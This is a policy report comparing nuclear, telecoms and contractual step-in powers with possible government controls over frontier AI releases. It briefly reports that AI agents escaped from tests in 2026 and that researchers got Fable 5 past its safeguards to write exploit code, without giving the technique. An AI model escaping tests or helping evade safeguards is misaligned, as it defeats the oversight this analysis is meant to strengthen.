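The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Each licence includes technical specifications, which set limits for the plant and the steps its operators must take if it exceeds one. The licence for Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, allowed up to one gallon of reactor coolant a minute to leak from sources the operators could not trace, but no leakage through the pressure boundary, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant. A plant that finds a leak through the pressure boundary must shut down within 36 hours, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The company must do this without waiting for a government order because the licence already requires it.

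Section 50.54 of the NRC's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), adds standing conditions to every reactor licence. One requires the company to answer the NRC's written questions, under oath if necessary, so the agency can decide whether to change or withdraw the licence. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. A plant's owner typically writes several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, so the inspectors concentrate on the equipment they consider most important to safety.

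Nuclear plant owners replace parts and rewrite procedures too often for the NRC to approve every change in advance. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR, section 50.59) requires the owner to compare each change with the plant's safety analysis, a document that describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. The owner needs a licence amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed, a possible new type of accident, and a departure from the established method of evaluating safety. Otherwise the owner may go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

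This saves time, but the owner makes the first judgment and the NRC may discover a mistake too late. Southern California Edison relied on section 50.59 for much of the steam generator replacement at San Onofre, though it sought amendments for some parts. A tube leaked in one of the two reactors in January 2012, about a year after that reactor's new generators entered service, and neither reactor ran again. Critics argued that a full review would have caught the design flaw, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

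Under section 50.109, the NRC can normally impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if it would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The cost test does not apply if the plant is breaking an existing requirement or if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public. In 1987, a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not weigh cost when it decides what adequate protection requires.

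Under section 50.80, nobody may transfer a licence, or control of the company that holds it, without the NRC's written consent. Otherwise, a company that could not have obtained a licence itself could get one by buying a licence holder.

Section 2.202 lets the NRC change, suspend or revoke a licence by order. The company can usually demand a hearing first, but the agency can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it or the company broke the rules wilfully. The company can ask to have the immediate effect lifted by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC therefore needs adequate evidence, but not proof that an accident is coming. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the government operate some plants after revoking their licences, which is a kind of step-in right.

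GAO found that by 2004 the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28 years. That was in 1987, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

### Britain's 36 conditions

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, covering design, construction, operation and decommissioning. ONR tells its inspectors that most conditions set a goal and leave the company to work out how to meet it. One condition requires adequate arrangements for controlling organisational changes that might affect safety, so a company may have to justify cutting its safety staff. Breaking a condition is an offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, an explanation by ONR's predecessor, HSE.

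A company needs its licence before it begins construction that affects nuclear safety, which usually means before it pours the first structural concrete. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) explains that an applicant can get the licence before it has finished its pre-construction safety report, provided it can show that the site is suitable and that it has the organisation to manage safety. ONR can then control the project stage by stage. A task force recommended wide-ranging reforms in November 2025, and ministers may change parts of this system in response.

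ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) marks six kinds of regulatory power in the conditions, of which three give ONR the most direct control.

| Power | What it does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The company may not start an activity until ONR agrees | Restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown |
| Approval | The company may not alter an approved arrangement unless ONR approves the alteration | Emergency plans |
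| Direction | The company must do what ONR orders | Shutting down a plant, operation or process |

The regulator holds a veto right where the company needs its consent to act, and a directive right where it can order the company to act. Condition 31 gives the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) both, because ONR can order a shutdown within a period it chooses and the company then needs ONR's consent to restart.

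At Hunterston B in Scotland, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) kept a reactor shut without having to issue an order. EDF, the operator, shut down one of the two reactors in March 2018 for an inspection, which found more cracks in the graphite core than the reactor's operating limit allowed. EDF then had to persuade ONR that the reactor could run safely with the cracks, and it lost the reactor's output until it did. ONR allowed a restart in August 2020, but only for about six months of operation.

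### The Davis-Besse order

At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to decide whether to shut down a running reactor. In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the metal tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure could eject the nozzle and the reactor would lose coolant.

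That August, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. By mid-November, the NRC had accepted inspection dates for all of the 12 most vulnerable reactors except Davis-Besse, whose owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

The main account of what followed is the NRC inspector general's *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The early drafts would have taken effect immediately, but an internal email, NRC's *Meeting to Discuss Orders* (2001), shows that the staff changed the date to 31 December. All six other reactors of the same make had cracks. The NRC's director of reactor regulation wrote that without an inspection, "adequate protection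 of the public health and safety cannot be assured". The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

Around 27 November, an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. The company offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February and, until then, to run it at 598 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 605, which might slow the cracking. It also promised extra training and a dedicated operator to respond to an accident.

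Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to consider the offer, and three voted to issue the order anyway. A manager then called a second vote on the narrower question of whether anyone expected a nozzle failure or another serious event before 16 February. Nobody did, and the director dropped the order. The draft order had required FirstEnergy to show that its nozzles were sound. The second vote depended instead on whether the staff could foresee an accident, which shifted the burden from the company to the staff, who had less information.

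When the plant shut down in February, FirstEnergy found cracks about the size and number the NRC had predicted. It then found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining that was not designed to hold the pressure. The NRC later made a preliminary estimate that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

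### Deference to cost and the demand for proof

The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied for the five commissioners that this finding was incorrect because the staff had agreed unanimously that the extra weeks raised no significant safety concern. According to ENR, an official in the inspector general's office said the office had not accused the staff of sacrificing safety. GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to settle the matter.

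The staff probably believed the plant was safe enough to run for seven more weeks. But they had chosen 31 December partly to save owners money, and one manager wrote that it would be "punitive" to shut a plant down while it waited for inspection equipment. Even if the staff never knowingly traded safety for money, cost seems to have affected how much uncertainty they would tolerate.

The choice of date also weakened the staff's case. Commissioners' aides asked why Davis-Besse would be safe on 31 December but unsafe on 5 January, and the staff had no good answer because the deadline had no technical basis. Any deadline is open to this objection. A better answer would have been that FirstEnergy had not shown the plant to be safe on either date.

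Many staff members also told the inspector general that they would not act without absolute proof that the plant was breaking the rules. GAO called this a "Catch-22", since the NRC could get such proof only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. Meserve denied that the agency had any such standard, and he was right about the law, which required only a lack of reasonable assurance. But the staff's accounts suggest that many applied a stricter test, partly because they feared a lawsuit. They need not have feared one, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the director that he would shut the plant down before 31 December if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough.

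The NRC's risk estimate for the decision was more precise than the evidence supported. Staff put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a loss of coolant at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370, for a combined risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year. GAO's consultants thought this figure too uncertain to be of much value, and even so it exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts. The estimate also concerned nozzle failure, whereas corrosion caused the greatest damage.

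The Commission partly accepted one criticism. The NRC had agreed to FirstEnergy's offer before both sides understood it. The "dedicated" operator would also have other duties. The NRC also took a year to write down its reasons.

### What the inspectors missed

Meserve's best argument is that nobody at the NRC knew about the corrosion when the agency accepted the later date. An order would have revealed the cavity only about six weeks earlier, and the acid had been corroding the metal for at least four years. The NRC's failure to notice during those years was therefore more serious than the delay.

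NRC inspectors had seen several signs. FirstEnergy cleaned boric acid off the containment building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though they had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid and rust repeatedly clogged the filters of the radiation monitors. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the report, but said he would not have thought it important at the time. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that NRC managers later accepted that the agency's work during that refuelling showed an "institutional failure".

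The numerical limits made the reactor seem safer than it was. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit for untraced leaks. The NRC also rated the company a good performer and so inspected it less, as Aghion and Tirole would expect of an overseer with many companies to watch. FirstEnergy made matters worse by misleading the agency. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC about the company's inspections of the lid.

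After the discovery, the licence gave the NRC ample control. Davis-Besse could not restart without the agency's approval, and it stayed shut for two years. By then the company had replaced the lid and the plant's managers. The shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million.

### Section 214 and China Telecom

Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a company needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to provide international telecommunications services from the United States. If the company has substantial foreign owners, the FCC usually consults a group of security agencies known as Team Telecom, led by the Justice Department. Team Telecom may support the application on condition that the company signs an agreement, for example to protect customers' records and let officials inspect its facilities. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the authorisation.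 CFIUS negotiates similar terms when an investor buys a company, but Team Telecom can also recommend new conditions or revocation years after the authorisation, when no deal is pending.

China Telecom Americas, a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned carrier, had operated under such authorisations for almost two decades and had given the security agencies written assurances in 2007. In April 2020, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the authorisations. The FCC did so unanimously in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services. It found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy or to disrupt American communications, and that the company had broken some of its assurances. It rejected further promises as a remedy because the agencies could no longer trust the company to keep them.

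China Telecom Americas argued in court that it deserved a live hearing and that the evidence against it was too weak. In December 2022, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's revocation. The judges held that the company had enough opportunity to respond in writing, and that the evidence supported the FCC's finding of a security risk. Like the NRC, the FCC could act on a risk without first proving that harm had occurred.

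Revocation still took 18 months after the agencies recommended it, so it would be a poor way to delay a product launch. It also covered only services that needed section 214 authorisation, so the company could keep offering others, such as space in data centres.

### Removing Huawei from British networks

Most telecoms companies in Britain no longer need individual licences and may operate if they follow general conditions set by the regulator, Ofcom. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added security duties and lets Ofcom order tests, interview staff and enter premises. Ministers can also designate a supplier as a security risk and direct network operators to limit or remove its equipment. The direction must be proportionate and necessary for national security. An operator that disobeys faces a fine of up to 10 percent of its turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach.

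In October 2022, the government used this power on 35 operators. It banned them from installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and gave them until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the network core, the most sensitive part, and until the end of 2027 to remove it from 5G altogether. When ministers first announced the 5G removal in 2020, they expected their restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The long deadlines show that even a strong directive right works slowly once a product is part of a country's infrastructure.

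Before the ban, Britain had unusually close access to Huawei's products. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the company's code, with funding from Huawei and oversight from British security officials. By 2019, the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because engineers could not confirm that the code they had inspected matched the software running in the networks. The inspections were still useful because ministers learned from them how much remained unknown. In 2020, American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which made its future equipment even harder to assess.

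### Which conditions a frontier model could meet

Licences gave these governments real control when the law defined the activity, the company had to stay within measurable limits, inspectors could see what was happening, and the regulator could credibly stop the activity. For frontier models, some of these conditions could be easier to meet than others.

The activity to be licensed is fairly easy to define. A law could require a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, or to offer one to the public. But a company can continue activities that fall just outside a definition, as China Telecom did with its remaining services. A developer might train a model just below the threshold, or improve an older one until it was as dangerous as a model above it.

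Limits are harder to set. Some would resemble a reactor's, such as rules on who may copy the weights, how a company isolates a dangerous test, and how soon it reports an escape. Limits on a model's behaviour require statistical testing. If testers try 300 attacks on a safeguard and all fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks of that kind would succeed. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 attacks without a success. Neither result would cover a new kind of attack, just as the leak limit at Davis-Besse did not reveal the corrosion.

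Resident inspectors could work at a developer's offices as they do at nuclear power plants. They would need access to training records, internal test results and staff. They would also need support from specialists, because inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw signs of corrosion but did not understand them.

A stop order could not recall published weights. Even for a model on the developer's own servers, the order would have to be politically credible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission hesitated to close one of 104 reactors for an inspection. Stopping one of a handful of leading AI developers would interrupt service to far more customers, who would complain to ministers within hours. Requiring consent before release would avoid much of this pressure, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model.

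A nuclear-style licence would therefore suit a hold request. It would be less useful to a ministry that wanted a safeguard removed, because nuclear regulators must use their powers for purposes such as safety and security. A law modelled on Britain's telecoms directions, which ministers can issue for national security, would come closer to supporting a change request.

Opponents can object that AI changes too fast for this kind of licensing. Reactor limits draw on decades of physics and operating experience, while a test of a model's abilities may be out of date within months. By the time a regulator had approved one model, its developer might be training the next. Rules based on today's tests could also favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, without making anyone safer.

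Nuclear regulation partly answers this objection, because it does not require a new licence for every change. A regulator could license the developer once, as ONR does before a reactor's design is complete, and then review only significant changes. Section 50.59 could be a model for handling updates.

| A reactor's owner needs approval if a change would | A developer might need approval if an update would |
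|---|---|
| More than minimally increase the frequency of a known accident | Make known attacks on the safeguards succeed noticeably more often |
| Create the possibility of a new type of accident | Give the model a new dangerous ability |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radiation | Weaken the protection of the weights or the isolation of tests |
| Depart from the established method of evaluating safety | Replace an agreed test with an easier one |

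The developer would make the first judgment, as Edison did at San Onofre, so it should have to send its evaluation to the regulator before the update. A summary every 24 months would come too late, because several newer models would be out by then. With goal-setting conditions like Britain's, the law would not need to contain the tests. The developer would propose and defend its own limits, and could change them with the regulator's agreement as the science improved.

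This reply deals better with speed than with measurement. A regulator still has to judge whether the developer's evidence is good enough, and for frontier models that evidence is often thin. The regulator could refuse consent until the evidence improved, as ONR did at Hunterston, but if it always did so, it might never approve the release of a new model. Legislators would have to decide how much uncertainty the regulator may accept. The NRC had no specific guidance on that question in 2001, and its staff decided it for Davis-Besse in a meeting that lasted a few hours.

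## Legal powers to review or stop the release of a model

Europe and the United States have no nuclear-style licensing for frontier models, so authorities that want to stop a release have to act against a particular model. The European Commission has an explicit power to do so. The US government did so in June 2026 under export rules that no court has tested on AI models. China requires a form of prior clearance. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public.

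### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models have stricter duties, and must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was hiring 38 more people for the work.

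| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Late August and 6 November |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if needed | None announced |
| Measures (Article 93) | Ask for compliance or risk reduction, or for the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None announced |
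| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" these measures. It can fine a developer that ignores the request. Consider again a developer whose new model would raise its sales by a fifth, and suppose a quarter of those extra sales are in the EU. If the Commission imposed the maximum fine, the extra EU revenue from defying a restriction would exceed the fine only if the restriction would have lasted more than about seven months.

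The Commission can ask a developer to reduce risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU. The clause on restricting and withdrawing models requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Commission could argue that it may restrict a model in an emergency without evaluating it. The developer would answer that a harsher measure cannot require less evidence, and EU courts do require measures to be proportionate. Evaluating the model first would therefore be legally safer for the Commission.

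These powers support a hold request within the EU market. They also let the Commission demand a safeguard that the developer has not proposed, which is a limited directive right. They do not support a change request, because removing a safeguard would be very unlikely to count as reducing a risk. If the Commission restricts a model, the developer can still offer it outside the EU.

### How long a European order would take

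The Commission would normally begin by asking the developer questions. If the answers were insufficient, it could evaluate the model and then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting measures. If the developer offered commitments during these talks, the Commission could make them binding instead of restricting the model. Article 93 does not require the talks, so the Commission could skip them in an urgent case.

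If the developer gets three weeks to answer, the evaluation takes six weeks and the talks take a month, the request to restrict the model would come about three months after the first question. A developer that released its model in the meantime could have been selling it for most of that time.

The Commission has moved more slowly than that so far. In late August, it sent its first formal requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two groups. One group went to leading developers and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped from tests.

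Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said formal investigations were possible. The Commission has more formal authority over releases than any American agency, but it depends on developers for most of what it knows. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, which would reduce that dependence.

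### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump created a voluntary review in his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order required agencies to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

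A May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length matters less than it would in a mandatory review, because a developer can release its model whatever the testers find. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release, but this does not limit agencies' powers under other laws.

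The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, already tested models by agreement. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do if someone got around its protections. The tests give the government considerably more information, but the agreements lead only to "voluntary product improvements".

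### Why Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

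Amazon researchers then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, which required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

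The letter did not detail the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had described the evidence to it only orally. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had said from the start that other public models could find the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested could also write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but other researchers could check this claim by running the same tests.

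Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again, citing "significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

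In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for government tests, among other things. Export rules do not let officials design a model's safeguards, but the licence requirement gave them leverage to obtain a stricter safeguard. They could use the same leverage to ask a developer to remove one. The developer could challenge that in court, but it might prefer to settle because it would be losing sales every day.

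### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's letter relied on two provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported cyber abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about such users. But the letter covered every foreign national, including those from countries not named in the second provision.

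Fable's users receive answers to their questions, not the model itself, which is a harder problem for the government. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

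The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal its abilities, because a rival can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Access to the weights, however, probably does count as a release of technology, according to the article. The department would therefore have a better case for stopping a developer from sending weights to a foreign company than for closing a chatbot to foreign users.

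No court decided the question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could send another such letter, and a developer would probably have to obey it while waiting for a court to rule.

OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June without first receiving a letter. It had good reason to cooperate, since Fable had been offline for two weeks. TechSpot reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had raised concerns, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Next Web (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default but called it the best route to a wider release.

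### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It commits the companies to four layers of controls:

1. Technical and operational controls on models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems.
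2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing, as Business Standard notes. It creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding", and it gives no official the right to see an audit or delay a model's release. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might sue a company that kept advertising its compliance after breaking its commitments. It has brought similar cases over privacy policies, but usually long after the product went on sale. The signatories suggest only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility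 Accord* (2026).

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers, religious groups and infrastructure operators. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around 1 February 2027.

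The announcement gives the group no power over releases. The group could still help the government act faster, because its leaders run agencies with their own powers and can take disagreements directly to the president.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits.

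None of the three laws requires an official's approval before a model is released. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left the ban out. The reports these laws require may help a state attorney general sue under broader laws, as California's did in November, but a judge would then decide whether to restrict the model.

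### OpenAI's proposal and its missing parts

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June order, proposed a mandatory federal review of the most capable models. CAISI would evaluate them before public release and recommend ways to reduce their risks. It could not approve or block releases, but developers would have to publish the findings and explain their response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

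In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines the plan clause by clause and concludes that most of what it requires does not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The plan does not define "severe risk", and the certified private assessors it relies on would have to be created. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI was ready, developers might for a time face no working rules. Khan suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government assessors could be quicker and more independent than a new private assessment industry.

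The deadline limits the review to what CAISI's staff and equipment can finish in time. If developers submitted 30 models a year and CAISI could run two 30-day evaluations at a time, it would finish about 24, and the other six could be released untested. OpenAI's reason for the deadline is fair, since an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a harmless model for months. Congress could address that concern and still give CAISI more leverage by starting the clock only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need, as the draft golden share does.

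Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival plan for a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Two days after that, Anthropic took Fable offline to comply with Commerce's letter. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

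## Step-in rights and operators of last resort

Most of the powers described so far leave the company in charge of its staff and equipment. These powers are of little use if the company goes bankrupt, abandons a service or refuses to obey. A step-in right lets someone else take over running a facility or service, usually for a limited time. Governments have used such rights, and stronger powers of the same kind, on railways, energy suppliers and steelworks.

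### How step-in works under a contract

Suppose a ministry pays a company to build and run a data centre, and banks lend most of the money. The banks will normally want a direct agreement with the ministry, because they could lose the money they lent if the ministry cancelled the company's contract. The periods below are examples, since each contract sets its own.

1. **Trigger.** The company defaults in a way the contract lists, such as becoming insolvent or suffering repeated outages.
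2. **Notice.** The ministry tells the company and the banks what is wrong and warns that it may end the contract.
3. **Time to cure.** The company gets 30 days to fix the problem.
4. **The lenders' turn.** If the company fails, the banks get 60 days to decide whether to step in. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, notes that the other party to the contract must usually keep performing it while they decide.
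5. **The ministry's turn.** If the banks decline, the ministry can run the data centre itself, hire another operator or terminate the contract.
6. **Hand-back.** Whoever stepped in returns control once the company can perform again.

Lenders who step in take on duties as well as rights. Under a standard agreement from Britain's Government Commercial Agency, the company they bring in becomes jointly liable with the original supplier for everything owed from the step-in date. A sample clause on Law Insider, a database of contracts, bars the authority from terminating the contract during the step-in period and requires it to deal with the lenders' representative. The clause also suspends penalties for the supplier's earlier failures until the lenders step out.

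The ministry could act sooner in an emergency. British contracts for privately financed hospitals and schools typically let the authority step in at once if there is a serious risk to health, safety or the environment, or if it has a statutory duty to act. The contractor still receives its full fee unless it caused the problem, in which case the authority deducts its own costs. If the authority spent £600,000 doing the work of a contractor at fault, a monthly fee of £1 million would fall to £400,000.

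Under the standard clause in the Australian Department of Finance's *Step-in Rights*, the customer returns control by sending a withdrawal notice that sets a date by which the supplier must resume the work the customer suspended. The clause does not oblige the customer to step in, and it preserves any right to terminate. The department recommends it for risky or long contracts, partly because stepping in may avoid the need to terminate.

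Public authorities seldom use these rights, according to *Contract termination and Direct Agreements*, guidance from the British government body NISTA. Stepping in exposes them to more risk, and the lenders' rights often come first. The ordinary procedure would also be far too slow for a dangerous AI model, since the ministry in the example would have to wait 90 days. The emergency route is faster but normally covers only what is needed to deal with the danger.

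A contractual right binds only the parties that agreed to it, so a government needs a statute to take over a company with which it has no such contract. In 1952, President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A section of the 1948 military draft law that is still in force lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for articles or materials for the armed forces. No court has decided whether the section covers an AI model that runs on a company's servers.

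### Trains that kept running

Britain's railway law requires the government to keep passenger services running when a private franchise ends and no other company takes over. The transport department therefore had a public company ready as the operator of last resort, which took over four English franchises between 2018 and 2023.

| Franchise | Transfer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Virgin Trains East Coast | June 2018 | The operator had promised the government more money than it could earn |
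| Northern | March 2020 | Poor service and failing finances |
| Southeastern | October 2021 | The operator had not declared more than £25 million it owed the government |
| TransPennine Express | May 2023 | Months of cancellations |

Passengers could board the same trains the next morning because little had changed except the management. The timetable stayed in place, drivers and station staff moved to the public operator, leasing companies still owned most of the trains, and the state already owned the track. The private operators did not return, so these were replacements rather than temporary step-ins.

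The transfers did less to solve workforce problems. Northern was still cancelling many Sunday trains more than four years later, partly because some conductors did not have to work on Sundays. A new owner takes over the staff's existing employment contracts.

### The cost of keeping Bulb open

When a British energy supplier fails, the regulator normally moves its customers to another company. Bulb Energy had about 1.6 million customers when it collapsed in November 2021, too many for a rival to take on at short notice during a price crisis. A court instead put Bulb into special administration, which requires administrators to keep supplying energy as well as deal with the company's debts.

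The administrators kept Bulb's staff and systems but had to buy gas and electricity with government money at soaring prices, and the government did not let them fix the cost by buying far ahead. Ministers first set aside £1.7 billion. A year later, the official budget forecaster put the cost at £6.5 billion. Prices then fell, and Octopus Energy, which took over the customers in December 2022, had repaid almost £3 billion by autumn 2024. The final bill was therefore much smaller than the forecast, but ministers had taken on the risk without knowing its size.

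An AI developer's administrator would also face an open-ended bill, but for computing power instead of gas. A developer that spent $20 billion a year on computing would cost about $55 million a day to keep running, before wages. Unlike an energy supplier with households to heat, the administrator could reduce the bill by limiting use or stopping the training of new models.

### British Steel: from directions to ownership

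In April 2025, the Chinese company Jingye was preparing to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that could make steel from iron ore. It had stopped buying enough raw material to keep them running, and a blast furnace that cools is very hard to restart. The government recalled Parliament for a Saturday sitting, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 became law that day.

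The Act let ministers direct a steel company's use of its plant while the owner kept its shares. Disobeying was a crime, and if the company disobeyed, officials could enter the site, by force if necessary, and do the work themselves. This directive right worked quickly because the workforce wanted the furnaces to stay open. Officials mainly had to find coal and iron ore and pay for them.

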